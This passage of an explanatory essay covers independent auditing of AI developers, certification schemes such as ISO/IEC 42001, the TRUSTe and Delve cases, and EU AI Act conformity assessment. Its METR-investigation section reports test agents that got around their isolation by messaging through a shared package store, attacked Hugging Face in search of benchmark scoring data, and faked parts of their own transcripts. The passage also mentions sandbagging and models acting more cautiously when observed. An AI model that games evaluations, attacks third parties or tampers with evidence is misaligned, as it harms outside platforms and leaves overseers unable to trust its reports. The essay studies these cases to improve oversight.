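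Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and the way its managers make decisions. This seems right, but it makes the auditor's job much harder. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for combining evidence about all three into an overall assessment of a company's risk, and they call for research to develop one.

### What black-box, grey-box and white-box access reveal

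The argument that auditors need to see inside models predates this proposal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

An auditor with black-box access can only send questions and read the answers. If the model gives dangerous instructions, the auditor has shown that it can. If it refuses every time, there are at least three possible explanations: the model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. The difference matters because a user might find a prompt that gets around the trained refusal, and someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filter.

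Grey-box access gives the auditor some internal information, and what the auditor can establish depends on what the company shares. The auditor might switch off the filters, or test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. If that version also fails to give useful instructions, the model probably lacks the knowledge. The auditor might also see logits, the scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Logits can show that a harmful answer was fairly likely even if it never appeared.

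With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the model and its internals, and can experiment on it. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The auditor can check for this by giving the model a little extra training. If it quickly becomes expert, it probably had the ability all along. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity while it answers. Karvonen and Marks needed white-box access to repair biased hiring models.

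People use labels such as "black-box" loosely. Brundage and colleagues call the access in an AAL-1 audit black-box, although it includes logits and the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. A report that mentions "black-box testing" should therefore list exactly what the auditor saw.

An auditor with white-box access to one model still can't tell from it which other models the company has, or why its managers decided to release this one. To find out, the auditor needs to see records and talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, particularly stresses talking to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

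In practice, developers decide who can examine their models and how much access they get. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, usually the same as any customer's. Researchers who investigate models without an invitation may lose their accounts or receive legal threats.

### Secrecy, security and the replies

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Model weights are extremely valuable, and each additional person or computer with access to them increases the risk of a leak. Auditors are also attractive targets because they may hold the secrets of several companies. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Privacy law also protects some training data,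 and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. Developers may also worry that an auditor will carry ideas to a rival.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, cautiously supports outside assessment. The Forum (2025) says it can complement the work of internal teams "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when an outsider is needed. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, sees the security risks of access as a reason to plan it more carefully. With support from Google, RUSI (2026) matched types of access to the risks they carry and proposed shared tiers of access, with controls suited to each.

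Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with similar problems. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may examine the target's secrets if its members stay out of decisions where they could exploit what they learn. AI auditors could work on a developer's premises, use computers that the developer monitors, and split the job so no one person sees everything. They would sign confidentiality agreements and pay for breaches.

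Secrecy can also protect the auditor. A good testing environment hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that does this on chips with protected memory, but only for small systems not in commercial use. The replies are therefore more convincing for documents, interviews and tests on company premises than for white-box work on the largest models.

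If a company still withholds information without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst about what it is hiding. Financial auditors do something similar when a client withholds evidence, which gives the client a reason to cooperate.

### Government testing before release

Governments have had some of the deepest access. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States have both tested models before release. Some of these tests covered the models' written reasoning and the developers' internal documents as well as the models' answers to questions. Both institutes found safety problems that the developers fixed before the models went on sale.

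AISI concentrates on dangers that could affect many people. It tests whether models can help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how far they can manipulate people's beliefs, and whether they can carry out long series of actions on their own. These tests evaluate models, and few cover how a company makes decisions or protects its model weights. A developer could pass every test and still have weaknesses that an audit of the whole company could find.

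Outsiders often learn little about how a model was tested. Developers usually publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards sometimes don't name the outside evaluators and often omit their methods. Companies also took part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and often changed their systems later without inviting evaluators back. Common methods may help. AISI says that in July 2026 an international network it belongs to completed its first guidance on good practice, written partly for private evaluators.

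Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private firms and nonprofits under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They also think it unwise to give a single institution so much power over AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The first came out in October 2025 and covered the danger of sabotage, in which a model secretly works against the people who use it. Anthropic argued that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read drafts of this argument, with and without the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and other internal material. METR and Anthropic both revised their documents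 several times as a result. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR's check of the removed passages may be as useful as its verdict, because readers cannot judge whether a company is right to hide a paragraph they have not seen. In the full review, METR (2025) reported that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. This gives readers some protection without revealing any secrets.

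Reviews of a later model went further. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and published separate documents on the February 11 and March 3 versions. Anthropic also let METR read a draft review by one of its internal teams, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. METR says it also tried to mark the places where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see (METR, 2026).

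In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic argument, about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated AI research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report, so it updated its review to match and listed how the two versions of the review differ. It promised a further update if the final changes affected its opinion. This process need not compromise the reviewer, since financial auditors also ask for corrections before a company publishes its accounts. It helps that readers can compare METR's opinions before and after the changes.

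All these reviews start from an argument the company wrote. METR can find a flaw in the reasoning or ask for more evidence, but Anthropic chose the question and assembled most of the material. This makes it hard for a reviewer to discover a risk the company never considered.

### Towards AAL-2

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examines the risks of the companies' own internal use of AI. This directly addresses portfolio blindness, because an audit of public products would miss the systems used internally. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

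Better access is a step towards AAL-2 but is not enough to reach it. An auditor at that level should also reproduce some of the company's tests, compare real decisions with policy, and check that the audited models match those in use. An assessment that does this for one company may be more useful than a less thorough assessment of four. But an assessor who sees several companies can compare them and may notice a safeguard that one of them lacks.

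### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's next large case began with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to break into target software. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the benchmark scored them, not for the answers.

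The incident illustrates two abstraction errors. The main model involved was internal, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed it. The danger also came from the combination of separate test environments, a package store that did not isolate its users, and persistent agents with impossible tasks. An auditor who examined one agent in one test environment could easily have found nothing wrong.

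Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August, four more than planned. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger set. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, with the models' reasoning intact, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

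They also tested whether the evidence was complete by picking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Cross-checks like this are one of the few ways to detect missing evidence, but this one was not fully independent because OpenAI had supplied the message board record as well.

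The investigators could not take data directly from OpenAI's systems or question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. Most of the transcripts were so long that METR relied on agents to analyse them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident, and METR reports that they made mistakes which the investigators did not notice for some time. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because the agents under investigation had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The AALs are mostly about catching a company that deceives its auditor, but here the AI system itself had tampered with the evidence.

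The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did, why they did it and how they cooperated. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would probably most want answers on these excluded topics. The investigation is also hard to place on the AAL scale, because the access was unusually deep but covered a single incident over a few days.

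OpenAI had considerable control over publication. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in broad outline, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had included more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. It also says that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. METR stands by its findings, but an auditor who needs the company's goodwill for the next job is under pressure even if no money changes hands. (METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.)

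### Standards for outside evaluators

METR had to negotiate these terms itself, and another evaluator might have accepted worse ones. Common standards would help. The *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, describes one attempt to set them, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. A checklist lets readers see whether an evaluation met the conditions. METR used the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

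*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's question about employment covers only whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

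AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If it still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These gaps would be fairly easy to close, and even with them, a checklist that readers can criticise line by line is better than private terms.

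The debate has since moved to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, with the right to publish. Anthropic could remove sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Other frontier companies have also committed to giving evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims and report publicly whether they hold. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings do not influence the company's decisions.

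Six days after Amodei's essay, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out stricter terms in an open letter. Companies should embed several independent organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, direct contact with the board, and protection from lawsuits or loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome. Companies could redact only to protect a short list of critical interests, and only through a time-limited process. METR's terms in August would not have met these conditions, because OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public.

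Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and a badge at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

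The models may also treat embedded evaluators differently. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI laboratory. An evaluator using a staff account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. It would be wise to repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

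## Certificates for AI management systems

Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers would cost at least $300,000. Most companies that build or use AI, including the one that ranks job applicants, could not justify that expense. They can instead buy a certificate for their AI management system. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023.

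### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

*What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists the standard's requirements under seven clauses, which cover context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management standards have the same structure, so a company that already follows ISO 27001, the information security standard, can reuse some of its work.

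The hiring company would first decide which parts of its business the system covers and whose interests it has to consider, such as those of applicants and the employers who pay for the rankings. Senior managers would approve an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. Staff would then assess the company's AI risks. They would also carry out an impact assessment, which covers matters such as safety and fairness, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology*. The company would then have to train people, keep records, monitor its systems, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct whatever goes wrong.

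An annex adds 38 controls, or specific safeguards, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. As RiskProfs explains, a company chooses the controls that fit its risks and justifies any exclusions in a document called a Statement of Applicability. A company that only uses AI bought from others could reasonably leave out many of the controls on development. The hiring company rents its language model, so it would struggle to justify leaving out the controls on suppliers.

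ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure for acceptable accuracy or bias. The company sets its own objectives, and the certifier checks whether it has a working method for pursuing them.

### How a company gets its certificate

The certifier is usually a private firm. In the first stage of the audit, its auditor reads the company's main documents, such as the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the Statement of Applicability, and decides whether the company is ready for the second stage. The auditor then visits, interviews staff and samples records to check whether people do what the documents describe.

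At the hiring company, the auditor might pick the last three versions of the ranking model and ask for each one's test results and the manager's approval. One missing approval would probably count as a minor nonconformity, which the company could fix on an agreed timetable. If the company had never assessed how its AI affects applicants, that would be a major nonconformity, which it would have to correct before getting a certificate. A colleague of the auditor who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on whether to grant the certificate.

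The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. Surveillance audits are shorter than the original audit, and each covers only part of the system. Before the certificate expires, the auditor examines the whole system again.

### Who approves the certifiers

Certifiers of management systems, whether for AI, quality or the environment, follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules on competence, impartiality and the conduct of audits. For example, a certifier may not help a client build its management system and then certify that system.

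ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard includes specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff because the market is new. Auditors who have spent their careers on factory quality or network security may know little about the problems particular to AI. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists ethics, data quality and transparency among these problems. The requirements for certifiers came out 19 months after the standard that certifiers audit against, and some companies obtained certificates in the meantime.

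An accreditor such as UKAS checks whether a certifier follows both sets of rules by reviewing its procedures and watching its auditors work with real clients. By September 2025 UKAS was doing this in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers were then close to approval for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more had applications under way. UKAS had also set up a technical committee to define good certification of this kind, so it was still working out what to look for.

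A firm can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited, so a buyer needs to check whether the certifier is accredited, by whom, and for which standard.

### A valid certificate and a bad model

Speeki, which sells compliance services, says that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not mean that anyone has approved or validated each of a company's AI systems.

Suppose it handles 100,000 applications a year. As in the earlier example, 5% arrive as scans and the model ranks 40% of those wrongly, which affects 2,000 people. The company has set itself the objective of a failure rate below 1%. Before each release, staff run 3,000 typed résumés through the model, find no serious failures, record the result and get a manager's signature.

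The auditor samples three releases and finds complete records for all of them. The company has identified the risk of bad rankings, set an objective, measured its performance and met the objective. It deserves its certificate, although the true failure rate is at least 2%, twice the company's own limit. A sharper auditor might ask why the test contained no scans, which would be a fair question because the annex covers data. But the auditor would be judging how the company chooses its test data, and would still not run the model.

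Certification could help once somebody notices the problem. If a few applicants complain, the company has to investigate and correct the cause. If the auditor returns a year later and finds 40 unopened complaints, the company could lose its certificate. The certificate is therefore some evidence of how the company handles known faults. It is much weaker evidence of how many faults there are, and rejected applicants rarely learn enough to complain.

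The certificate's scope also matters. The company could certify only the team that runs its customer-service chatbot, then put the certifier's logo on a website that mostly advertises the ranking model. Anyone relying on the logo should ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability.

A product certificate would avoid some of these problems because it is a claim about the product itself, as the CE mark on European goods is. Certifiers who issue product certificates work to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. A certificate for the ranking model could name the version, the test and the highest failure rate allowed. The test would still miss the fault if it contained no scans, and the certificate might have to lapse whenever the company changed the model.

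### Schemes that test the system

Singapore's AI Verify tests AI systems directly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, introduced it in 2022 and made the software free for anyone to use and modify in 2023. A company runs the software on its own model and data to test fairness, robustness (whether the result holds when the input changes slightly) and how far people can explain the model's outputs. The company also answers questions about its procedures, based on 11 principles of AI governance.

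The test produces a report with no pass mark, and the company does the testing itself unless it brings in someone else. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AI Verify would give the hiring company measurements, but only on test data that the company chose. The original software was built for models that classify or predict, and the agency later released a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for language models.

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025. Certification combines an outside audit of the applicant's safeguards with technical tests designed to make the agent fail. Testers repeat the tests at least every three months, which limits the damage from configuration drift. The certificate can also help a company buy insurance against the agent's mistakes.

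When a certificate is linked to insurance, the insurer loses money if the certified agent causes harm, so it has more reason than an ordinary certifier to want tests that find faults. But claims may take years to arrive, while fees and premiums come in immediately, so this incentive may be weak at first. It also applies only to losses that somebody can claim for.

### Whether certificates separate good companies from bad

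ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for much evidence on this, but there is more on older certificates. The best-known warning concerns TRUSTe, an American organisation whose privacy seal appeared on sites such as eBay and Microsoft's. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

A seal is good news about a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites:

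P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

If the seal is easy to get, dubious sites can be more likely to apply for it, because they have more to gain from looking respectable. Economists call this adverse selection.

Edelman used data on about half a million of the most popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave a new email address to every form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and searched for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the lists of sites certified by TRUSTe or its stricter rival, BBBOnLine.

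| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, against 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so the seal failed the test. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It was smaller but still present among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

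The problem seems to have grown over time. Edelman found old membership lists and checked how the sites on them behaved later. None of the 28 sites on the January 1998 list were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on the January 2006 list. Early members, such as large, respectable companies, may have given the seal a reputation that later members benefited from.

One objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe used different criteria. SiteAdvisor marked sites down for spyware and excessive email, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors take a seal as a sign of general good conduct. This seems right, and people could easily misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way, as a sign that a company's models are fair.

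TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both figures could be correct even if the certified sites were no better than average. TRUSTe's record after certification was also poor. By its own published figures, it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and Edelman notes that it did not require a member to change anything in response to any of them.

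BBBOnLine's results look better, but they include only three bad sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its reviewers examined applicants in more detail, which made the process slow, and the scheme issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. A certifier that checks properly may have trouble growing, particularly if a competitor's seal looks just as good to the public.

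In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle FTC charges that it had deceived consumers. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

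TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out most of its reviews (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). The FTC (2015) finalized the settlement in March 2015. The settlement banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, required it to keep detailed records of its children's privacy scheme for ten years, and made it pay $200,000. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while a seal could cost a large client up to $7,999 a year.

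Studies of management-system certificates are more encouraging. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, although the total cost of injuries did not. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities with major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, cut their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for the facilities' earlier pollution and compliance records.

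Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates, and neither study can fully rule this out. Still, there are plausible reasons why these certificates worked better than TRUSTe's. Certifiers visited the companies, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. The polluting facilities also answered to environmental regulators, who had their own information about emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on wrongly rejected job applicants, so companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are under less outside pressure to improve their results.

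### Certificates without proper checks

The crudest hollow certificates falsely claim accreditation. IAS, an American accreditor, keeps a list titled *False Claims of Accreditation* of organisations that put its symbol on certificates although it had never accredited them. It added several between December 2025 and January 2026. A buyer can usually catch such certificates by looking up the certifier in the accreditor's directory.

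The compliance start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for ISO 27001 certification and for SOC 2 reports, in which an American accountancy firm gives an opinion on a company's security. In March 2026, an anonymous former client alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the start-up drafted the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper checks.

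The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own business. According to the 259 reports that covered a period of operation, no client had a security incident, a significant change of staff or the loss of a customer during that period. The conclusion about incidents was missing the same word in each of these reports.

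DeepDelver also describes how little the clients had to do. The software offered ready-made minutes for board meetings, and DeepDelver's own company accepted minutes for a meeting that never took place. An auditor could have exposed the problem quickly by asking one director about that meeting.

Delve denied issuing any audit reports in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, that reports based on a common standard naturally resemble one another, and that its templates are only starting points. In April, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, said that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards, and offered free repeat audits. Kaushik also said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network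 and had stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work, but blamed the posts on a cyberattack and a smear campaign, and said they mixed invented claims with data taken out of context. One of the audit firms that DeepDelver names has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, a consultancy. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

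Delve's explanation accounts for some of the evidence, since companies that follow the same standard will have similar controls and a draft is not a signed opinion. But it does not explain why 259 different companies would have identical test results. DeepDelver also compared some drafts with the final reports and found that only the auditor's signature differed. If the documents are genuine, how somebody obtained them does not affect this comparison. It is weaker evidence about what Delve's staff and the auditors intended, which DeepDelver claims to know.

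The accusations concern security rather than AI, but ISO 27001 (security) and ISO/IEC 42001 (AI) certificates are issued through the same process, and much of the evidence for both is the same kind of paperwork. Software that can write a plausible policy for one standard can also write one for the other.

Accreditation does not always prevent failures like these. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) held UKAS accreditation and certified building products, including the cladding panels and one type of insulation on Grenfell Tower in London, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. By the time the tower was refurbished, such certificates had become a powerful marketing tool, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*. The inquiry found the BBA's examination of how both products behaved in fire "seriously deficient" and its certificates misleading. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex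 and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* notes that the BBA had accepted wording proposed by the manufacturers. The inquiry also criticised UKAS, which was responsible for checking the BBA, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*. The BBA's certificates were based on examining products instead of organisations, but this did not protect against a certifier that did the job badly.

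UKAS suspended the BBA's accreditation on February 26, 2026. This was unusual: according to the *United Kingdom Accreditation Service statement on BBA suspension* (2026), fewer than 20 of UKAS's nearly 3,000 accreditations were then under a UKAS-imposed suspension. UKAS said its contract with the BBA prevented it from publishing the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were related to the failings the inquiry found. The BBA could not issue new accredited certificates during the suspension, but its existing ones remained valid until they expired.

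## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require a provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the EU market. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, by contrast, is voluntary. The requirement makes conformity assessment the closest thing so far to a single process that settles whether an AI system is lawful. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

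### From classification to the CE mark

A provider first has to work out whether its system is high-risk. Some systems qualify because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws. Other systems qualify because of what they do in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

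The model that ranks job applicants falls under the employment category in Annex III. The Act exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as software that only converts résumés to a standard format. The ranking model would not qualify, because recruiters rarely read past its first 20 names, so it affects whom they consider. It also profiles applicants, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

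The hiring company would then set up a risk management process covering health, safety and fundamental rights, and maintain it for as long as the system is in use. Its training and test data would have to be relevant and sufficiently representative, so a test set without scanned résumés would be a legal problem as well as a technical one. The system would also need logs, instructions for employers, a way for people to oversee it, and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking applicants.

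All this goes into a technical file, which describes the system's design, data and test results. Since the company rents its language model, it would need information from the model's developer. The Act requires a written agreement between them on information and technical access. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, added fines for breaking this rule. The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data, reporting serious incidents and monitoring the system after sale.

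If the system passes the conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes the provider legally responsible for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. The provider then adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally, and usually registers the system in an EU database. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. An employer who sees a CE mark without a number on a hiring tool can tell that no notified body assessed it, though few employers are likely to know this.

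### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider assesses its own compliance. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical file. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for that product.

| System | Procedure | Does a notified body take part? |
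|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Annex VI or VII if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, otherwise Annex VII | Yes, unless the provider can and does choose Annex VI |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, including employment | Annex VI | No |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | The product's own procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements | Often, but some laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards do without |
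| Cars, aircraft and, since the omnibus, machinery (Section B of Annex I) | The product's own law, which is to take in the AI requirements | Depends on that law |

Seven of the eight areas in Annex III rely entirely on self-assessment, and providers in the eighth, biometrics, can sometimes choose it. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

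Under Annex VI, the hiring company would check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examine its technical file, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It would not have to send the results out for approval. A national regulator could ask for the file later, and fines for breaking a provider's main duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). The fines give the company a reason to be honest only if it thinks a regulator might look.

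A notified body working under Annex VII can see much more than a certifier of management systems can. It gets access to the training, validation and test data, can ask for more evidence, and can run its own tests. If it has no other way to verify compliance, it can examine the model itself, including its parameters. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years and can be renewed after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

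In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) consider this continuing surveillance essential. A one-time inspection reveals little about a system whose behaviour changes or is hard to predict, so an assessor also needs to know how the company deals with surprises. Annex VI requires only one assessment of the quality management system and no later audits. The researchers write in a personal capacity, but they work for Germany's national accreditation body, which accredits the kind of organisations that would gain from more outside assessment.

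They also found weaknesses in the rules for products. Some older product laws allow procedures in which nobody audits the manufacturer's quality management system. The European Commission proposed to correct this in the omnibus, but its draft also removed the AI Act's technical checks from product assessments. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor might then examine the organisation but not the AI system. The final omnibus requires both kinds of check.

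AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law governing that product requires outside assessment, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from that requirement. As a result, custom-made software that informs a diagnosis could fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even if a mistake could kill the patient.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

An engineer cannot test for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without knowing what that means for a particular system. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, and checks the results. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong with the system.

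The presumption of conformity is limited. A quality management standard creates no presumption about accuracy, and a regulator with good evidence can overturn the presumption that does exist. The AI Act also allows national authorities to demand changes to a fully compliant system if they find that it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Jacobs and colleagues add that a CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability.

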